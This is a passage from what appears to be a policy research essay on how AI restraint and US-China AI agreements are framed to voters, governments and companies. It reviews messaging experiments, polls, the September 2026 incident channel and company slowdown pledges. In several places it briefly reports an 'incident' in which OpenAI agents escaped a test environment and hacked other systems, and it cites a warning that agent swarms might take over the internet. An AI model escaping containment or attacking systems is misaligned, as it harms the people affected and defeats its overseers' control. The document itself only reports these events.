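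Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with the first statement, on military investment, by 27%. Since people agreed only weakly to begin with, that may be a small change in absolute terms. No article significantly raised support for cooperation, not even Hawking's, which was the closest to a "mutual gains" message.

These results don't show that fear works and common humanity doesn't, because both articles warned of war and they quoted different people. A significant result for only one article also doesn't show that the two articles' effects differed. Testing three articles on two statements makes six comparisons, and if the messages had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time.

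The second statement described cooperation as a sacrifice, and Americans on average still weakly agreed with it. If the researchers had shown half of the participants the statement without the clause about giving up advantages, they would have run something close to the missing experiment.

Three small experiments from online forums tested more dramatic messages. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a chat channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China's AI has begun rapidly improving itself.

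| Event | Estimated chance without the scenario | With the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

Together, the four differences were barely significant (p = 0.040). Two other experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. One used a similar crisis, and the other asked people step by step whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI.

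The first experiment measured what people expected and the other two measured what they wanted, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. Someone who has just imagined a crisis may think a treaty is more likely without wanting it more. Support also had little room to rise in the two later experiments, because participants already rated their agreement at between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7 when asked whether a joint international project would be better than a race.

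All three are weak evidence. With 20 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. That is more than three times the effect that Hurlstone and colleagues' "slower growth" graph had on adults who didn't know what others had chosen.

### Lost jobs or human extinction?

In the previous section's models, the main benefit of restraint is a lower chance of catastrophe. Campaigners have found it hard to persuade people with this benefit. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI.

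In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about human extinction came last overall. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

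This method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade people. The researchers didn't compare the messages with no message at all or measure support for any policy. Participants also had to judge what would persuade them, which people may not know.

Even if the ranking is right, a minister shouldn't necessarily promote an AI cap by talking about jobs. A cap designed to prevent a loss of control might save few jobs, and voters who supported it to protect jobs would feel misled. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs also rarely connected that worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

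Extinction may be easier to raise with the public now than it was in October 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests one reason opinion could change. The research firm played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions as they listened. In July, the script supported its claims about future catastrophes with warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident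 named after the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophes no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If the story made the difference, it did so by giving people new information, as the skin cancer study did in Reagan's White House. Presenting the agreement as a gain works only if the listener already believes in the danger it removes.

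### Praising the technology and praising the agreement

A speech about mutual gains can easily turn into praise for AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, show why this could be risky. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses enormous amounts of energy, or to read nothing. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

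| Outcome | Change after the positive message | Change after the negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues present only weak evidence for their conclusion that the positive message lowered support for regulation. The drop of 4.2 points was not statistically significant at the usual level (one-sided p = 0.069). Of the two versions of the message, only the one from a news outlet produced a significant drop, of 6.0 points. The evidence that the negative message increased support is stronger. Both messages changed people's views of the rules only about a fifth as much as they changed their views of AI.

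The direction of the effect makes sense, because people who think a technology is clean have less reason to want environmental rules for it. The same logic applies to a cap on frontier AI. Suppose a voter thinks the cap would prevent harm worth 20 and delay benefits worth 15, for a net gain of 5. A speech that makes the benefits of AI seem a third larger raises the value of the delayed benefits to 20, which leaves no net gain. If a speech instead convinces the voter that the cap would prevent harm worth 25, the net gain doubles to 10. Both speeches could appear under the heading "AI for the benefit of all", even though the first promotes the technology and the second the agreement.

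Praising AI helps the agreement only when people get the benefits through signing, as with the technology-sharing clause in the earlier example. Listeners also have to believe the praise. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

In Li's surveys, people who saw AI as good for society also tended to trust a wide range of organizations and governments with it, including those of the rival country. A more positive message may therefore have an advantage. But this is only a correlation, and people who are generally trusting may be less worried about both AI and the institutions that handle it.

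### Polls on safety and beating China

The experiments above randomly assigned participants to read different texts. In a typical poll, everyone answers the same questions, so when two polls disagree, the cause could be the wording, the date or the people who took part. Polls still show which comparisons make restraint look attractive, and American pollsters tried many such comparisons in 2026.

When people consider American leadership in AI on its own, they tend to value it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. An earlier survey by the research organization RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), reported 72%. Most of this difference probably comes from how the two organizations counted.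 RAND included everyone who rated leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and Pew's total would be 77% if it included the 34% who answered "somewhat important".

When people rate AI safety and competition with China separately, they give safety a higher priority. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A March poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens, also found that more people supported safeguards on AI than thought it important for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating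 China, survey finds*).

Asking people to choose between the two goals gives less consistent results. In April, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But in September, a Politico poll found people split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Voters may take "stricter rules" to mean something careful companies can tolerate, while "slow down" makes the sacrifice explicit. If so, polls about rules will overestimate support for a pause.

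The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about several such choices in June. The institute is not neutral: it campaigns for public oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks and has a sister organization that lobbies for legislation, as the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) explains. It does publish its questions in full, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) include these results:

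| First option | Second option | First | Second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More government safety review of advanced AI | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage | Giving developers freedom to innovate | 71% | 17% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI | Required safety measures | 21% | 66% |

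The first two rows are consistent because voters chose the option that sounded more secure in both. They preferred safety to speed when the question presented safety review as protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and other national security threats, and they preferred strategic advantage to openness in the second question. A minister could therefore present an AI cap as a security measure, provided that voters believed it would bind the rival too.

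In the last two rows, the same voters judged almost the same ban, and support for it fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to required safety measures. This drop is much larger than any effect of wording in the AI experiments, but it isn't strictly a framing effect, because the voters had a different choice to make. It means a cap will look better beside an uncontrolled race than beside ordinary safety rules, so opponents of a treaty would do better to offer national rules than no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar preference for a middle course, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

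*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) argues that support for oversight persists when the wording changes, because it ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. But the questions were about different policies, such as voluntary tests and required standards, so the range can't show how much the wording mattered.

The institute's question on international cooperation is the most relevant to a treaty. Voters read that AI risks cross borders and that working with allies would make standards more effective. They also read that an agreement could constrain American companies while China continued without restrictions. After reading both arguments, 55% supported shared standards and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, the figures were 49% and 33%. The question was about working with other countries in general. A treaty that bound China would answer part of the opponents' argument.

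Engagious found that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. RAND's survey also found some support for a multinational approach. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that "none of the above" was the most common answer when people chose whom they would trust to manage advanced AI. But among those who did choose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, and people who valued American leadership were no less likely to want a multinational one.

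The obstacle may be doubt that China would keep its promises. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. The pollsters also asked people twice whether they wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. After people considered the threat of Chinese leadership, 33% said yes, which the group describes as an increase of 14%. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without reading about China, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the reminder.

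### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read the same AI treaty described as either a mutual gain or a sacrifice, though such an experiment would not be difficult to run.

All participants would first read the same facts about an imaginary treaty between the United States and China. For example, each country's largest models might now use 100 units of computing power, each country might plan to use 300, and the treaty would cap both at 200 and allow inspections. One group would then read that both countries will be able to use twice as much computing power as they do today. Another would read that both will have to give up a third of what they had planned to use. A control group would read only the facts. Because everyone has seen all three numbers, the two descriptions add no information, so a difference in support would have to come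 from something else, such as loss aversion.

A few additions would make the results more useful. Half of each group could consider a version of the treaty that also includes sharing medical AI, so that researchers could compare the effects of better wording and better terms. Half could read an opponent's reply, as voters would in a real campaign. Besides stating their views, participants could divide a small bonus between campaigns for and against the treaty. The researchers should also ask participants how dangerous they think AI is and whether they expect the rival to comply, because the wording might change those beliefs.

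The experiment would have to be large. If about 55% of people support the treaty, the number needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two wordings is roughly

15.7 × 0.55 × 0.45 / d²

in each group. A difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,550 people per wording, and a difference of 3 points about 4,300. Finding out whether the wording matters more under one set of terms than under another would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

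Researchers would also need to run the study in both the United States and China. The promise "We will be able to inspect their data centers" might win over Americans who distrust China, but Chinese citizens would hear it as a concession by their own country.

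## How is AI restraint presented to governments, and what have they agreed to?

An AI treaty between the United States and China would require two governments that distrust each other to accept the same limits. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Advocates of cooperation have presented it in at least four ways, most of which change what a government would receive as well as how the deal sounds.

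| Presentation | What it offers the other government | What it assumes about that government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global public good | Safety that no country can be shut out of | It will contribute even though it could benefit without contributing |
| Shared threat | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | It fears the same accidents |
| Exchange | Technology or other benefits in return for limits | It wants the benefits more than it wants to race |
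| Pressure | Relief from a threatened penalty | It would rather accept limits than suffer the penalty |

### Safety as a global public good

A public good is something that everyone can use and nobody can be shut out of, such as a stable climate. In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues examined the implications of describing AI safety as a public good. Blomquist's co-authors include researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so the idea has some appeal on both sides of the rivalry. This description lets a government claim that it is serving both its own country and the rest of the world.

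The description also highlights governments' reason to free-ride, though Blomquist and colleagues point out that a great power might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. Suppose a safety measure costs a state 3 and reduces the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost that state 100, the measure is worth 5 to it, so the state should go ahead whatever other countries do. The United States was in this position with the Montreal Protocol. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still drive each other to race.

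People who call AI safety a public good also mean different things by it. In September 2024, an international group of scientists meeting in Venice stressed safety protocols and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, stressed scientific knowledge of AI's capabilities and risks. A United Nations advisory body added the capacity of poorer countries to develop and govern AI. A government could endorse all of these without canceling any training runs.

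Even safety research is hard to share, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable, and a state may want to keep those from its rivals. Blomquist and colleagues raise two other problems. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few states and companies that build frontier AI may escape blame for neglecting it, and poorer countries may worry that safety rules will hold back their development. One way around the first problem is for a state to improve its own safety rules first. The United States did this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and its changes later contributed to international standards.

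### Protection from a shared threat

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has led the American side of the talks with China. In a speech on November 10, he described the talks as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Unlike an appeal to partnership, this framing doesn't require either government to like or admire the other.

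It does require both governments to believe in the danger. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents, may have made that easier by giving them a concrete example. A shared threat can also lead to an argument about who should act first. Chinese officials could reasonably say that an American company's agents carried out the attack, so American companies should be the ones to slow down.

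Some Americans have presented the talks as serving their own country. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials thought AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument might win over American hawks, but Chinese officials can read it too, as with the minister's speech to parliament, and they would then have a reason to disclose less.

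### Technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar exchange for AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems with other countries as a reward for joining. They would also work together to stop outsiders from undercutting them, for example by controlling exports of advanced chips.

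Offering China chips in exchange for AI restraint would work only if China wanted them. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip the United States lets them buy from Nvidia. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent attributes this to China trying to build its own chips. If so, China may not give up much for access to American chips of that class. It would probably value better chips more, but American officials least want it to have those, because they could help it train the models that a cap would forbid.

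### Pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the claim that China won't accept a deal to limit the pace of AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle describes the bargain as trading throttling for pacing, which suggests that China would escape the pressure by agreeing to the limits.

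As a hypothetical example of how a threat differs from an offer, suppose joining a deal is worth 3 to China and refusing it is worth 4.

| | China refuses | China joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No offer or threat | 4 | 3 |
| The US offers a benefit worth 2 for joining | 4 | 5 |
| The US threatens a penalty worth 2 for refusing | 2 | 3 |

The offer and the threat both make joining the better choice for China, but the offer leaves China better off than before, while the threat leaves it worse off. An American official could still call the deal made under threat a mutual gain, because China gets 3 by joining instead of 2 by refusing. Chinese officials would probably compare that 3 with the 4 they had before the threat and call the deal a loss.

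A threat also has to be believable. If Chinese officials thought there was a 40% chance that the United States would carry it out, China would lose an average of 0.8 by refusing, less than the 1 it would lose by joining. They should refuse unless they put the chance above one half. If they behave like the politicians in the disease problem, who mostly gambled when the outcomes were described as deaths, the threat would have to be even more convincing.

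Carrying out a threat could hurt the United States too. When it raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Officials were still trying to restore the supply in September 2026. China can therefore answer trade pressure with its own, though this doesn't prove that a threat over AI would fail.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and it tightened the restrictions three days before the two presidents met in November. A restriction encourages the other side to show restraint only if that side knows that doing so would end the restriction, so this isn't a test of Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

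### The case for racing, and its critics

All four presentations compete with the idea that the United States must win an AI race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has called a technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

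This argument persuades even some people who want to slow down. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a safety slowdown, in which he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. People who hold both views would want a slowdown only if it preserved the American lead, and Salib and Goldstein think China would reject a deal that made that lead permanent.

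Racing has the practical advantage that a government can do it without anyone else's consent and without trusting China. Recent events have made that trust harder. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. An official who believes the accusation has little reason to expect China to keep a promise about training runs, which are easier to hide than finished models.

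Chinese critics argue that the United States can't seek cooperation on AI while trying to keep China behind. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, said the United States was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. It wanted the two countries to put cooperation first and limit competition. China has an interest in saying this, since it is behind and would gain if the restrictions ended. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made a different argument, comparing safety to brakes that drivers must be able to rely on before they can accelerate with confidence. Presenting safety as a way to go faster may appeal to a government that wants to catch up, but it isn't an argument for a cap.

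In the United States, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in 2025 that an AI arms race with China would have no winners. Judging by the models in an earlier section, this is true only if racing is dangerous enough, so critics of the race need to convince officials of the danger before "no winners" will seem accurate to them.

### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (It was the first under the countries' trade mechanism. Officials had already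 discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.)

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ in little more than the name of the technology and one preposition.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | AI |
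| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for all AI, not just AI that greatly outperforms people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Both governments still announced the same commitments, which is a small piece of evidence that governments don't need a common label to reach an agreement, at least when the terms are undemanding.

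Both governments used the language of mutual benefit for their wider relationship. The fact sheet is titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese commerce ministry referred to "win-win cooperation" when describing the trade talks. But neither government had accepted a limit on AI that an opponent could call a sacrifice, so the agreement can't show whether such language would make a limit easier to accept.

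The AI channel was also part of a larger package. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists other results of the summit, including a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce, further work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and a Chinese commitment to buy American coal. Either government might have accepted the channel partly to avoid jeopardizing the rest of the package.

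The United States and China presented the agreement's relation to the rest of the world differently. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Beijing, a reporter asked whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American approach than to China's. A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The two governments could each explain the dialogue in terms that suited their own positions, which was easier because the agreement has so little detail.

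### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session by the start of December. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue on November 24 as set for November. Officials could have met privately, or the governments may count their leaders' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen as the next exchange. Bessent had said before that meeting that it would advance the dialogue.

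Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This goes further than a statement by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and it doesn't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

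People on both sides had hoped for more from November. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time for specifics in September. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the next session define a serious risk and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. It also called for more countries to take part. Bessent expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article went further and suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

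Such a requirement would be a form of restraint because it could delay a release. Rules for reporting incidents would not be restraint, but they would make the September agreement more than a promise to talk. As of November 17, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

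### Why was an incident channel easier to accept than a slowdown?

A government can have a selfish reason to report its own accidents. Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory in country A and attacks hospitals in country B. Without a warning, there is a 20% chance that B thinks the attack is deliberate and retaliates, which would do A 50 units of harm. A prompt warning reduces the chance to 5%. This lowers A's expected harm by 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units, so A should warn B unless admitting the accident would do A more harm than that.

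A slowdown is harder to agree on than an incident channel because a state can gain by breaking it. In the earlier example of an AI race, at the lower level of risk, a state gained 1.1 by racing while its rival held back. Hiding an accident may spare a state embarrassment, but it doesn't put that state ahead in AI. An incident channel also doesn't change which country is ahead, so even leaders who care mostly about relative gains can accept it. Trump could agree to one and still oppose new guardrails.

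Experts disagree about how much trust the channel needs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who argued that the two sides only have to recognize that they are both vulnerable. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, thought substance would come only after they had built mutual trust. It is probably true that the two sides can set up the channel without mutual trust, as Sun suggests, but that they need trust to use it. In the example, a warning helps A only if B believes it, and B might suspect A of passing off a deliberate attack as an accident.

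In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Through regular talks, officials could also learn whom to call and what the other side considers serious.

If the channel works, it could lead to stronger agreements. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Chen similarly said of farm trade that starting with something relatively easy can build trust. Reports of real accidents could also change what each government believes about the danger, and therefore what it expects to gain or lose by racing. But officials might instead cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI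 governance in Singapore, expected the channel to do little to reduce competition, because companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two initiatives in November 2026 tried to involve more countries. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

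| | US-China agreement | Paris Call | UN proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has accepted it | The United States and China | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Nobody yet, because governments would still have to write it |
| Main content | Talks and a channel for incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | A framework within a year, backed by independent oversight |
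| Limit on how capable AI can become | None | None | Undecided |

The Paris Call and the US-China agreement both include warnings about incidents, which suggests that a wide range of governments and companies find such warnings acceptable. The Paris Call goes further than the US-China agreement on testing, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves signers room to decide when outsiders may examine their models, and the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Even so, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

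They may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the Paris Call's wording. The United States has objected to international AI rules in general. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. A government with that position would probably stay out however the organizers described the benefits. The US-China agreement differed from the Paris Call in its wording, members, terms and accompanying trade deals, and any of these could explain why Washington accepted the US-China agreement but not the Paris Call.

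Guterres's proposal would require the most of governments, since independent oversight would let outsiders judge whether they were managing the risks. The United States seems almost certain to oppose it. China is harder to predict because it has long wanted the UN to lead on AI but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. It could support a UN framework that promised poorer countries access to AI and still reject one that allowed inspectors into Chinese data centers.

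## How is AI restraint presented to companies, and how have they responded?

The American and Chinese governments agreed to report AI incidents but not to slow development. Some AI companies have promised more. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that development should slow, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Company leaders usually present restraint as acceptable if their rivals do the same. That is mostly a claim about the terms of a deal, and competition law makes it hard for companies to agree on those terms.

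### What a company gains and loses by holding back

Suppose three AI companies are each deciding whether to delay their next model by three months to make it safer. Each delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and a catastrophe would cost each company 300. One company's delay is worth 3 to each company, including any that don't delay. A company that delays alone loses 10 in sales because customers switch to its rivals. If all three delay, customers have no better model to switch to, and each company loses 4. A company that launches while the other two wait gains 8.

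| | Change in sales | Value of lower risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company delays alone | −10 | +3 | −7 |
| All three delay | −4 | +9 | +5 |
| The other two delay and the company launches | +8 | +6 | +14 |

A campaigner could truthfully tell these companies that restraint is a mutual gain, because each gets 5 if they all delay and nothing if none do. But a company does best by launching while the others wait. It would need some private benefit worth more than 7 to delay alone, and one worth more than 9 to keep to a joint delay it could safely break. (The numbers leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which a company has little financial reason to count.)

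A reputation for safety might provide some of that private benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, as customers' other suppliers sometimes do. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, without figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. The advantage also shrinks as rivals copy the practice, which is good for safety but reduces what the first company gains by adopting it.

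AI companies seem to have less commercial reason to avoid accidents than airlines do. Amodei says that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, said in an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) that people don't tolerate airline crashes, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures." He suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they avoid disasters. Airlines have a strong commercial reason to be careful because passengers and regulators punish crashes. Presenting safety as good for business won't give AI companies the same reason if their customers don't react to failures in the same way.

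Lawsuits could make carelessness more expensive. If better safeguards cut a company's yearly chance of losing a $2 billion case from 5% to 2%, they save it an average of $60 million a year. A government could also protect companies from lawsuits if they follow its safety rules, which would make executives more willing to accept the rules. Amodei opposes this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own.

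The remaining option, a common rule, helps the most in the example. It raises each company's payoff from 0 to +5, because no company has to fear delaying alone and none can take the tempting 14. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitments. A company that expects to hold back has good reason to want this, but so does one that hopes to burden its competitors, so outsiders find the request hard to judge.

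### The slowdown announcements of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which requires the least cooperation from others. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

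In the essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He also reassured companies that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and that pacing did not mean halting training. "Pacing" sounds less like a sacrifice than "pausing", but it also requires less of companies, so a company that accepts pacing and rejects a pause may simply be responding to the terms rather than the wording.

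Other leaders replied within hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four biggest companies' new position as putting safety before growth, "even at a cost". So readers could see the same announcements described as a sacrifice in the news but as requiring almost no sacrifice in Amodei's essay.

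In the example, each company loses less from a joint delay than from delaying alone, but it still loses 4. Amodei's phrase is more accurate about a company's position relative to its rivals, since no company falls behind if all of them slow equally. An equal slowdown suits the leader best. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company in third place might reasonably see an equal slowdown as a promise to stay third, and it would need a share of the benefits or a chance to catch up before it could call the deal a gain.

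Companies that supply AI developers may see no gain in a slowdown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that days after the essay appeared, Nvidia's chief executive argued against slowing down and advised, "Run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so a slowdown could cut its sales without protecting it from any competitor.

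The companies had already been moving toward agreement, so Amodei's words may not explain why it came so suddenly. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The Hugging Face incident had also given every company new information about what AI agents could do. The essay may have helped by letting each leader see that the others would say the same thing in public, which matters in a stag hunt even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

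### Does competition law allow a joint slowdown?

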